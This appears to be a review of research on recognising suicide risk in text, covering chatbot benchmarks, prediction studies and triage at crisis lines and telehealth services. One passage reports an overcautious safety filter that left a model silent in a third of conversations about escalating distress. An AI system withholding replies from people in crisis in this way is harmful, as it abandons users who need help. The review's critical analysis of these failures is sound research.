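Researchers test current models mostly on conversations with fictional users. The largest recent example is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises, and 25 models wrote the replies. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, and a clinician finalised it. Three other language models then judged whether each reply did those things.

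The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the user's distress. The best met 93.3%, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. These percentages measure what the replies said, which can differ from what the models detected. A short reply that gives a crisis line's number without naming the crisis might not meet the criteria, even though the model had evidently detected signs of distress. Llama wrote the shortest replies, with a median of 111 words against 320 for a typical model, and longer replies tended to meet more of the criteria.

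Clinicians disagreed about whether replies met the recognition criteria. When three of them judged a sample of replies, any two gave the same verdict on 75.1% of these criteria, the lowest figure for any of the seven kinds of criteria. They marked about three-quarters of the recognition criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time. The clinicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33.

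Rein and colleagues ruled out two plausible causes of the disagreement. Clinicians did not agree more when the user stated their distress openly (74%) than when it was subtle (79%), and they did not agree more on criteria that quoted the user's words. The remaining explanation was that they held the reply to different standards. Some seem to have wanted it to name the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on the danger without naming it, and the instructions did not specify which was right. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as recognition, so the 75.1% should not be read as a measure of how well clinicians can spot suicide risk.

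Models that recognised a crisis often still gave an incomplete response. Replies met every recognition criterion in about 68% of the scored conversations. In 35.3% of those, the reply missed at least one step the clinician had asked for to connect the user with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model. The researchers examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help during the conversation, though often a generic one. In 8% of the 200, nothing offered was adequate to the risk the user had expressed.

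A separate safety filter can override a model's own judgement. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its runs, apparently because of a filter in front of the model. The researchers could not tell whether the filter was added by Anthropic or by the service they used to reach the model. It reacted more to agitation than to danger, leaving 34% of the conversations about escalating distress without a reply, but fewer than 1% of those about planning a suicide. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty final reply in 1.7% of its runs.

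VERA-MH, a test from the mental-health company Spring Health, also uses a language model to play the user. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether its automatic scores could be trusted. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each specifying the user's level of suicide risk and how open the user was about it. Language models acted out these profiles in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated how safely the chatbot behaved in each conversation, without knowing which chatbot it was. A language model rated the same conversations using the same form.

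The clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77, and the model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. This gives some support for using the model as a judge. However, the clinicians worked for the company that developed the test, had trained together on its form and received feedback along the way, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. The automatic judges missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians' majority rated as potentially very harmful.

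The judge's most frequent serious complaint, made about half of the conversations, was that the chatbot never properly asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger.

Rein and colleagues cite a later study that ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. The same gap between recognizing risk and acting on it therefore appears in two tests with different conversations and scoring, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of either one.

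### What a script can be right about

A scripted user has no inner state, so a model is right if it identifies what the author meant the user to be experiencing, such as suicide planning. With scripted conversations, researchers know the intended answer, put nobody's privacy at risk, and can test a new model in the week it comes out. But authors write the signs of distress that they know how to recognise. A real person may hide their thoughts, contradict themselves or show distress in a way that no clinician would think to script.

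Clinicians' ratings of the VERA-MH conversations did not always match the profiles given to the language model that played the user. They matched on the user's level of risk in 71.6% of ratings, but on how openly the user talked about it in only 36.5%. In 53 of the 59 mismatches over risk, the clinicians saw less risk than the profile specified. The error could lie with the clinician or with the language model, and there is no real patient to ask. Bentley and colleagues treat the result on openness as a weakness, since guarded users are the ones a safety test most needs to represent.

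Scripts could also be a good way to measure false alarms, because it is easy to write messages from people who mention death or loss but are not at risk, such as a novelist who wants help with a death scene, a widow who misses her husband, a student with an essay on suicide rates, or a teenager who is "dying" of embarrassment. DistressBench describes no such controls. It includes conversations about grief and fear of death as examples of distress, so a model that treated every message as a possible crisis would not score lower for it.

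VERA-MH does better because some of its profiles carry no suicide risk and chatbots lose points for detecting risk where there is none. But it has only ten profiles, so it can cover only a few kinds of harmless user. Arnaiz-Rodriguez has a "no crisis" category, but GPT-4o mini assigned the labels in the main test, so any harmless message it mislabeled as a crisis would count as one. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, wrote 125 artificial journal entries, some with suicidal thoughts and some without, which is closer to what is needed.

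In an early test on Reddit posts, described in the BERT review, GPT-3.5 caught every case, but 43% of its flags were wrong. In the Lebanese study, the trained English model wrongly flagged 6 of the 42 helpline calls that were not high risk, or 14%. Because 30% of the test calls were high risk, 73% of its flags were still correct. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 1% of people were at high risk, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

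SuiChat-CN comes closest to testing how models handle harmless text that resembles risky text. Every excerpt was selected because it contains a suspicious word or phrase, and about 35% turned out to involve no risk. Six leading models wrongly flagged between 8% and 27% of these harmless excerpts as showing some kind of risk. GLM-5.1 had the lowest false-alarm rate but recognised only 42% of the excerpts that expressed depression, while DeepSeek-V3 had the highest and recognised 80%. All the excerpts came from groups about suicide, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would misread other writers, such as a novelist or a grieving widow.

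## Predicting suicide attempts and deaths

An expert can rate a helpline transcript the same day, but finding out whether the caller later attempts suicide can take months or years. Researchers usually rely on hospital records and death certificates for this. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies that tested machine-learning models against such sources, covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of hospital-treated self-harm. These episodes can include self-harm without any wish to die. The review excluded studies that relied on people's own reports of self-harm.

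A cohort study follows everyone in a group, such as all the patients of a clinic, and records who comes to harm. A case-control study starts with people who have already harmed themselves or died, and picks others to compare them with.

| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
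| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The PPVs in all four rows use the cohort studies' base rates of 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either. In those studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and more than four in five flags were false alarms.

The pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, so being flagged multiplied a person's odds of harm by at most about 10. Spittal and colleagues calculated how well a model with a ratio of 10 would perform in six populations, and how much better one with a ratio of 50 would do.

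| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after a psychiatric hospital stay | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after a psychiatric hospital stay | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
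| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The 66% for repeated self-harm covers a whole year, but someone deciding whether a patient can safely go home needs a forecast for the next few days or weeks, when fewer people will harm themselves. After a psychiatric stay, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a PPV of 30%.

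Most of these models used diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, so the review isn't direct evidence of what people's own words can predict. Words might predict better, because they may show how someone felt months after the last entry in their medical record. But whatever data a model uses, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 for half of its flags in the general population to be correct. To reach that ratio, a model that flagged half of the people who would die by suicide within the year could wrongly flag only one in 20,000 of everyone else.

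### Comparison groups that make prediction look easy

The few studies in the review that analysed free text mostly used clinicians' notes and a case-control design. Bittar and colleagues (2019), for example, compared patients whom a British health service had treated for self-harm with other patients of the same age. One in five people in the sample was a case, and 61% of the model's flags were correct. At the same sensitivity (63%) and specificity (90%) but a base rate of 2.1%, only about 12% would be correct. The real figure would probably be even lower, because the study looked only 30 days ahead.

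Results can still be distorted after the base rate is corrected. Sensitivity and AUC don't depend directly on how many cases a researcher recruits, yet both were much higher in the case-control studies of self-harm than in the cohort studies. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of comparison group. One Turkish study in the review compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Identifying who is at risk is much harder for a psychiatrist on a ward, where nearly everyone is unwell.

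Differences in design also help explain why another review was more optimistic. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pooled 42 studies and reported an AUC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. But only five of the studies tested a model on data from a separate source, and nine were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured the predictors and the outcome at the same time. Identifying from a survey which pupils have already attempted suicide may be useful, but it does not show that a model can predict future attempts.

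### Posts, interviews and clinical notes

Researchers who study text also use "predict" to mean several things. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) predicted self-reported risk. They collected a year of posts from 1,002 American adults who had answered the C-SSRS questions online. Of them, 36% reported at least a wish to be dead, and 13% reported a method, an intention or a plan.

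A model that predicted the risk of any suicidal thoughts directly from the posts had an AUC of 0.62. A second model, also trained to predict personality, loneliness, depression and other traits as intermediate steps, reached 0.75. For the more serious group, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.70. During testing, both models used only the posts. The extra questionnaires probably helped because they gave the second model more to learn from than a single yes-or-no answer for each of about 700 people.

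The people the second model correctly flagged rarely wrote about suicide. They used variants of "suicide", "kill" and "die" 72 times, but only once in a message directly about suicide. A more typical use was "my back is killing me". The words that set them apart included "cry", "sad", "pain" and "hospital", which are similar to the words associated with depression in Eichstaedt and colleagues' study of Facebook posts. The model may therefore be detecting distress or poor health in general.

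Ophir and colleagues compare their result with a 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, which covered 50 years of research and found AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58 for predictions from demographic, psychological and medical factors. The comparison favours the Facebook model because Franklin and colleagues pooled studies that followed people over time, whereas the Facebook users were reporting thoughts they had already had.

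A study by the psychologist Yosef Sokol and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Personality Assessment*, also used self-reported risk. Touro University's *AI Detects Suicide Risk Missed by Standard Assessments* (2025) describes how 164 people recorded spoken answers to 15 prompts about themselves and their future. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored the answers for "future self-continuity", or how connected a person feels to their future self. Participants also rated how likely they were to attempt suicide on a scale from 1 to 7, and the model's scores predicted these ratings better than standard questionnaires did. According to *Beyond Likert Scales*, scores from two versions of the model agreed strongly with each other and correlated with scores on an established questionnaire about the same trait.

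Sokol wants to assess risk without asking about suicide directly, partly because people may be afraid to answer. But the researchers tested the method against answers to a direct question, so the study cannot show whether the method works for people who would hide the truth, who are the people it is meant to help most.

*Large Language Models Can Forecast Suicidal Ideation From Future Self-Narratives* reports on a study of 164 adults who gave interviews about their future selves. One language model wrote two stories about each person's future, one with a possible suicidal event and one without. A second model measured how plausible each story was, given what the person had said. Eighteen months later, 82.8% of the people for whom a suicidal future had seemed more plausible reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 47.6% of the others (AUC 0.70). The study predicted suicidal thoughts, not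 attempts. The researchers had also deliberately recruited many people at risk, so the rate was high even in the group with lower scores.

A study published in 2018 tested a model on posts by people who had previously attempted suicide. Some participants donated their posts through the site OurDataHelps, and the researchers added Twitter users who had publicly given the date of an attempt. They compared 418 people who had posts from the six months before an attempt with 418 others matched for age and gender. At a threshold where the model wrongly flagged 10% of the comparison group, it identified 70% to 85% of those who had attempted suicide.

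The researchers estimated that if 6% of the people screened went on to attempt suicide, about 35% of flags at that threshold would be correct. Based on Franklin and colleagues, they put the figure for clinicians at 4% to 6%. That is roughly the base rate they had assumed, so the comparison treats clinicians as no better than chance. At the rate of 1.5% a year that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm in the general population, only about 11% of the model's flags would be correct. The sample was also mostly young women. Almost everyone in it had survived, and people who die in a first attempt may write differently.

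*Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' notes to study suicide deaths among American veterans. The researchers compared 4,584 veterans who had died by suicide with 22,657 who were alive on the same date. The deaths came after the notes were written, but the researchers already knew who had died when they assembled the sample. They removed all notes from the last six days, which might have described the final crisis.

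Levy and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by matching the two groups on the suicide-risk score that the veterans' health service calculates from its records. The notes could therefore help distinguish the groups only if they contained information not reflected in the score. Using the notes alone, the language models had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64. Adding patient characteristics raised the best AUC to about 0.75. The language models did better than simple word counts in seven of nine comparisons, but mostly by small margins. The researchers used older BERT-type models without adapting them to the task, so newer models may do better.

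The notes also contain clinicians' opinions. Words that influenced the predictions included "suicide", "risk", "assessment" and "alert", which clinicians may write because they are already worried. As with the interviewers' questions in the depression studies, a model that detects this worry may be of little use to the clinician who wrote the note, though it could help a colleague who has not read it.

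### Clinicians, scales and a single question

Spittal and colleagues found that machine-learning models were about as accurate as the risk scales clinicians have used for decades, which also have modest sensitivity and a low PPV. In the meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues, whether a person had expressed suicidal thoughts predicted later suicide with an AUC of 0.68, close to the 0.69 for machine-learning models in cohort studies. The populations differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

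Clinicians' judgments may be most useful as one input among many. A 2025 study led by Kate Bentley, which the review includes, tested a model on American patients whose suicide risk clinicians had already evaluated. The model flagged 70% of those who harmed themselves within 180 days, but only 2.2% of its flags were correct, because just 0.4% of the patients harmed themselves in that time.

### Silence and sudden change

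Even better software cannot detect suicidal thoughts that leave no trace in a person's writing. In McHugh and colleagues' analysis, most people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Some had probably denied having them, and others may not have had them yet. Most of the studies did not use structured questions, so some people may never have been clearly asked.

About two-thirds of people who die by suicide told someone beforehand that they were thinking about it, the psychologist Matthew Nock told Federal News Network. A person may confide in a friend but say nothing to a doctor, so private messages might contain warnings that medical notes lack. A program could find those warnings only if the person had put them in writing and allowed it to read them.

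Timing also limits prediction. Low (2024) points out in *Speech and text psychometrics* that suicidal symptoms can appear suddenly and be absent during a clinical interview. If someone's state changes within hours, a message written in the morning may be a poor guide to their state that evening. In the OurDataHelps project, posts written three to six months before an attempt were about as informative as those written closer to it. The researchers concluded that their model detected who tends to be at risk, not when the risk is greatest.

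Among veterans already at high risk, the best AUC for a language model was 0.61 with notes from the last 30 days, but only 0.52 with notes going back 270 days. Recent text may therefore contain some information about timing. But the base rate is lower over a shorter forecast period. If the 2.1% of patients who harm themselves in the four weeks after a psychiatric stay were spread evenly over that time, about 0.075% would do so on any one day. When a model with a likelihood ratio of 20 predicted self-harm for that day, it would be right about 1.5% of the time.

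### Care according to need

Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use these models to decide who gets care after self-harm. The models classify as low risk most of the people who will harm themselves again or die. If only the high-risk group gets intensive treatment, most of these people will not receive it, and most of those who do would not have harmed themselves again during the follow-up period even without it. A low score can also falsely reassure staff.

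They recommend that every patient receive an assessment of their needs, treatment for problems that can be changed, such as drinking or low mood, and aftercare that trials have shown to work. Cognitive behavioural therapy, safety planning and brief follow-up contact can all reduce repeated self-harm, and a hospital can offer them without first sorting patients by risk. According to the review, the 2022 guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) likewise recommends that a mental-health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment after an episode of self-harm. The professional should try to understand with the patient why it happened and make sure the patient is offered the care they need.

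The case against screening the wider population is similar. Spittal and colleagues judge that the models fully meet one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme and partly meet another. American guidance is divided on screening for suicide risk by other means. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary-care clinics to screen their patients, but the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts.

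Spittal and colleagues suggest that AI could instead help identify what is making a patient's life harder. Text seems well suited to this. For example, someone who writes that they have been drinking every night since a divorce has named two problems a clinician can ask about. Such problems are also much more common than suicide, which makes a high PPV easier to reach. The researchers have not tested the idea, and they ask whether it would work better than talking to the patient and their family.

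### Using a risk score to direct scarce care

A hospital may be able to assess everyone who arrives after self-harm, but a health service with millions of patients cannot phone them all every month. Simon and colleagues (2018), one of the studies in the review, ranked American patients who had visited mental-health specialists by predicted suicide risk. The top 5% accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Calling those patients would reach nearly ten times as many of the people who would die by suicide as calling a random 5%, though only about 0.3% of the patients called would die by suicide in that time.

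Whether the call is worthwhile depends on its cost and how much it helps. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective if a model had a sensitivity of at least 17% at a specificity of 95%, while cognitive behavioural therapy required a sensitivity of 36%. The average model in the cohort studies of suicide and of self-harm meets both requirements. Spittal and colleagues object that such a high threshold gives help to only a few people and misses more cases than it finds. This is a strong reason not to withhold care from everyone else, but a weaker reason not to offer extra care to the people flagged.

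The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried the second approach since 2017 through its REACH VET programme. Once a month, a statistical model uses 61 items from each patient's health record to estimate their risk of suicide over the next 30 days. It flags the top 0.1%, which was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator contacts the patient's clinicians, who review the treatment plan, get in touch with the patient and offer more care where it could help.

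Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, reconstructed the model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide within 30 days, including 3.4 of the 6,276 the model had flagged. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.05%, and it missed 98% of the deaths. Even a perfect model could not have had a PPV above 2.8%, because it had to flag 35 times as many people as died.

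The results were better for attempts and deaths combined. The flagged group accounted for 325 of the 2,236 cases, a sensitivity of about 15%, and the PPV was 5.2%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 150, far above the pooled figures in Spittal and colleagues' review. The PPV was still low because only about 0.036% of patients attempted suicide or died by suicide in a month. Better recording may explain some of the high ratio, since staff in close contact with flagged patients are more likely to learn of an attempt.

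Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the programme helps. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared outcomes before and after the programme began, using data on 173,313 people. According to Harris and colleagues' summary, patients in the programme completed more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of them had new safety plans. The probability of a recorded suicide attempt fell by 5%, but the evaluation found no effect on deaths.

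Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. They compared flagged patients with those just below the threshold, and adjusted for the difference between similar groups before the programme existed. A hazard ratio of 1 would mean no difference. After 24 months, the ratio for suicide was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24, a range that includes both a large fall in deaths and a moderate rise. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would require about 1.4 million patients, roughly five times as many observations as they had.

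The evaluations are therefore evidence that the extra contact reduces attempts, but its effect on deaths is uncertain. They do not show how much the model contributed, because they did not compare it with another way of choosing patients. For example, offering the same calls and safety plans to everyone who had recently left a psychiatric ward might have worked just as well.

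## Crisis lines and telehealth: ordering the queue by risk

The veterans' programme ranks patients once a month, but a crisis line may need to rank waiting people within seconds. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers. According to its *Annual Trends*, people contacted it more than 1.5 million times in 2025, more than in any earlier year. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, the researcher danah boyd, who sat on its board, explains that when there are too few counsellors to meet demand, the service triages, putting those at most physical risk first.

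### Why a queue can tolerate errors

Crisis lines offer better conditions for reading risk from text than social networks do. People who write to a crisis line want a stranger to understand what is wrong, so they have a reason to describe it. Suicidal thoughts are also common among them. Crisis Text Line reports such thoughts in about 20% of its conversations. A counsellor also soon asks the person directly, which can correct a wrong guess by the software.

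Most errors therefore make people wait longer. A false alarm moves someone up the queue and delays everyone they pass. A miss leaves a person in danger waiting behind people who are safer, which can be serious if the wait is long or the person gives up. But the score isn't used to decide who gets help or whether to send the police.

### From a word list to a trained model

Crisis Text Line tries to find people at imminent risk, which it defines as having suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and a time frame of a day or less. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) describes the first attempt, a list of 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. If a texter's first few messages contained any of them, the conversation went to the top of the queue. The list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed people who described what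 they were about to do without using a listed word.

The replacement learned its words and phrases from past conversations. After each conversation, the counsellor fills in a survey that includes the texter's level of risk. The developers took the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had later rated as high risk, and measured how strongly each phrase went with that rating, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

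PMI = log (share of high-risk openings containing the phrase / share of all openings containing it)

If a phrase appears in 4% of high-risk openings and 1% of all openings, the ratio is 4. The logarithm of 4 is positive, so the phrase counts as a sign of high risk. A phrase that is rarer in high-risk openings than in others gets a negative value. The new model in effect predicts from the first few messages what the counsellor will report at the end. It no longer gave top priority, for example, to a person who wanted to talk about a friend's suicide.

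A later version used neural networks but still read only the opening messages. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that this version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that 94% of high-risk texters could now reach a counsellor in under five minutes. The model was trained on all conversations that counsellors had tagged "suicide", which cover a much broader group than people at imminent risk.

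### What an accuracy of 90.2% means

Crisis Text Line tested the 2017 model on more than 45,000 new conversations and announced an accuracy of 90.2%, with 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list. It did not give the model's sensitivity, PPV or the share of high-risk conversations in the test.

About 3% of conversations in the organisation's first decade involved imminent risk. At that rate, a program that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the model. In 1,000 conversations, 30 would involve imminent risk and the model would make 98 errors. Even if it found all 30, the 98 errors would be false alarms, so only 30 of its 128 flags, or 23%, would be correct. If it missed some of the 30, the PPV would be lower. The test sample may have contained a larger share of high-risk conversations, in which case the PPV could be higher.

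A PPV of 23% would be poor grounds for sending an ambulance, but it could work well for ordering a queue. In the best case, the first 128 people in the queue would include everyone at imminent risk, while 128 people chosen at random would include about four of them. The 98 people at the front who were not at imminent risk would have the conversation with a counsellor that they had asked for, but earlier.

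The comparisons with the word list are also hard to interpret without the starting figures. If the list had missed 40% of high-risk texters, a 13% reduction would leave about 35% missed, and if it had missed 10%, about 9%. The 86% for the later version comes with no false-alarm rate, which matters because a program that put everyone at the top of the queue would find 100% of those at risk without getting any of them answered sooner.

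Crisis Text Line also says that 99% of its conversations end without an "active rescue", meaning a request for emergency services. Most of those conversations involved no suicidal thoughts. Among texters at imminent risk, who account for 3% of conversations, counsellors calmed the crisis in 69% of cases and requested emergency services in the other 31%, or about 1% of all conversations. These figures measure how conversations ended, not what happened to the texters afterwards or how much the triage software contributed.

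### Counsellors' decisions as the truth

Outside researchers have published fuller results for similar models, but most of these models read far more than an opening message. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, by Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis app whose counsellors are clinical social workers. The counsellors had rated 14.7% of the conversations as more than low risk. A neural model that read whole conversations had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 93% and a PPV of 60%.

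A simpler model based on word frequencies had almost the same AUC, 0.88, but a sensitivity of only 40% and a PPV of 76%. Much of the difference between the two models is therefore due to their thresholds. Neither could order a queue, because each analyses a conversation only after it has ended. Such a model could still flag conversations in which a busy counsellor forgot to record a risk.

Four reviewers then re-read the 65 test conversations on which the neural model and the counsellor disagreed. They sided with the model in 15 of the 32 cases where it had given the lower rating. In the 33 cases where it had given the higher rating, they sided with it 13 times according to the article's table, but about 20 times according to its text. On either count, the counsellor may have been wrong in many of the disagreements. The reviewers had less information than the counsellors, who could sometimes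 see a client's earlier conversations. They also didn't re-read conversations where the model and the counsellor agreed, so they couldn't detect mistakes that both had made.

A model trained on counsellors' labels is likely to share their mistakes. If counsellors seldom ask a certain kind of texter about suicide, they will record few suicidal thoughts in that group, and the model will learn to rank such people low. Triage could reinforce this error, because a counsellor who sees that the software has flagged a texter may ask about a plan sooner and more persistently, and so find more risk among the people already ranked high. None of these studies measured that effect.

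Counsellors can ask about a plan before they label a conversation, as the operators did in the helpline study by Ma and colleagues. But a label is less trustworthy when it records what staff did instead of what the person said. One experiment in *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could separate two groups of Crisis Text Line conversations. In the first group, texters expressed a desire for suicide but had no plan, means or time frame. In the second, a supervisor had started an emergency intervention. The test set had 2,152 conversations from the first group and 206 from the second.

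A supervisor contacts emergency services when a texter is in immediate danger and cannot agree on a way to stay safe. Two texters in equal danger can therefore get different labels if one has a more persuasive counsellor. The experiment also left out everyone between the two groups, such as texters with a plan but no time frame and those at imminent risk whom a counsellor calmed. Supervisors would find these texters the hardest to judge, so the task was easier than the real decision.

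Low and colleagues scored each conversation for language related to 49 known risk factors and added simple counts of words and messages. Mentions of lethal means were the most useful feature. The ratio of the texter's words to the counsellor's came third, mentions of police or prison fourth, and the number of messages from the counsellor fifth. Some of these features may reflect an intervention that had already begun, since a counsellor who is considering calling for help may bring up the police and keep the texter talking. The researchers suggest that, after proper validation, such a model might be used where there is no counsellor, such as on social media. Several of its most useful features would be unavailable there because they depend on the counsellor's messages.

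They also tested how early the model could recognise these cases, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average PPV across thresholds, and it equals the base rate for a model that guesses. It was 0.52 after 28 messages and 0.62 for the full conversation. The article gives 0.22 as the score for guessing, but only 9% of the test conversations ended in an intervention, so it is unclear how far above chance the model was. By the 28th message, a counsellor may already have asked about a plan, so this tests whether the model could warn a supervisor early, not whether it could order the queue.

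Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, tried much the same task at Sahar, an Israeli chat service. They compared 312 chats that volunteers and supervisors had escalated to the police or child-protection authorities with 2,997 others that involved suicidal thoughts. Their model, which counted phrases from a specialised dictionary, had an AUC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 49% and a PPV of 47%. Talk of a specific plan and intention was the strongest sign of escalation, while the language of depression was a weak sign against it. A model of general distress may therefore be a poor basis for triage, because nearly everyone in the queue is distressed.

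Levi-Belz and colleagues also had three psychologists label 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels. The two sets of labels agreed fairly well (kappa 0.73), which makes it less likely that the volunteers' labels just reflect their individual habits. However, the psychologists were also limited to what the volunteers had thought to ask about.

### Finding a crisis among messages about appointments

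Telehealth services can also order messages by risk, but a much smaller share of their messages come from people in crisis. Patients of Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, can message their care team at any time. Most messages concern matters such as appointments and prescriptions, but occasionally a patient writes in a crisis, and those messages used to wait in the same queue as the rest. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's solution, Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1).

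CMD-1 first filters out messages that contain none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "feel terrible". A classifier then scores the remaining messages based on their words and short phrases. Every ten minutes, the system posts the likely crises to a chat channel, where crisis specialists review each one and mark whether the flag was appropriate. A "crisis" here includes thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else, self-injury and domestic violence, as well as ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

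The researchers trained the classifier on 721 messages. Because crises were rare, they added messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis, which raised the share of crises to about a third. They set a low threshold after staff decided that missing a crisis was 20 times worse than raising a false alarm. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan says that the clinical teams who use a model should make this choice, not the people who build it.

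| | Test on past messages | Live use, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 98% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| PPV | 35% | 66% |

On past messages, the model flagged nearly everything, and its PPV was barely above the base rate. It did far better in live use. The 97% specificity covers only messages that passed the filter. Including the harmless messages the filter had already set aside, the whole system's specificity was about 99.7%, high enough for two-thirds of its flags to be correct even though crises were so rare. The specialists had to review roughly 25 flags a day, which was manageable.

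The much better live results are hard to explain. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages in the first test were unusually hard to classify because they came from patients who were about to have a crisis. But by their counts, about 70% of the harmless messages they labelled came from a random sample that had passed the filter, like the messages the model scored in live use. If the model had wrongly flagged only 3% of those, its specificity in the first test should have been near 70% or higher. They retrained the model on more messages before launch, which may have helped, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

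Their other explanation is that crises were rarer in live use. When they randomly removed harmless live messages until a third of the remainder were crises, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82. But the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so random removal should have left it about the same. The article also reports a typical score of 0.019 for harmless live messages, which is above the stated threshold of 0.01 and would mean that the model flagged more than half of them. Perhaps the live system used a different threshold. The PPV is the most trustworthy of the live figures, because a specialist judged every flag.

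The sensitivity is less certain because nobody systematically re-read the messages that CMD-1 left unflagged. A missed crisis was counted only if other staff noticed it and a specialist recorded it, as company policy required. The article gives the number of missed crises as 4 in one place and 28 in another, and the higher number would lower the overall sensitivity to about 93%. Unrecorded crises would also lower the sensitivity. If they made up one in 1,000 of the 92,676 unflagged messages, it would be about 80%. Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages would have given a better estimate.

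### Faster replies

Before CMD-1, patients' messages waited more than nine hours on average. During the live test, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that time was spent waiting for the software to post the message, since specialists usually dealt with a flagged message within a minute.

This is a huge improvement, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates it. The "before" figure is an average, which a few messages left over a weekend could inflate, while the "after" figure is a median. The measured time also ended when a specialist reviewed the message, which could be some time before anyone contacted the patient. If CMD-1 missed a crisis, the ordinary staff who read patients' messages still had to notice it.

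Crisis Text Line's gains were smaller because its waits were shorter to begin with. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the service's model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. The slowest quarter waited more than 35 minutes before the model and more than 11 after it. For someone in immediate danger, that reduction probably matters more than the change in the median.

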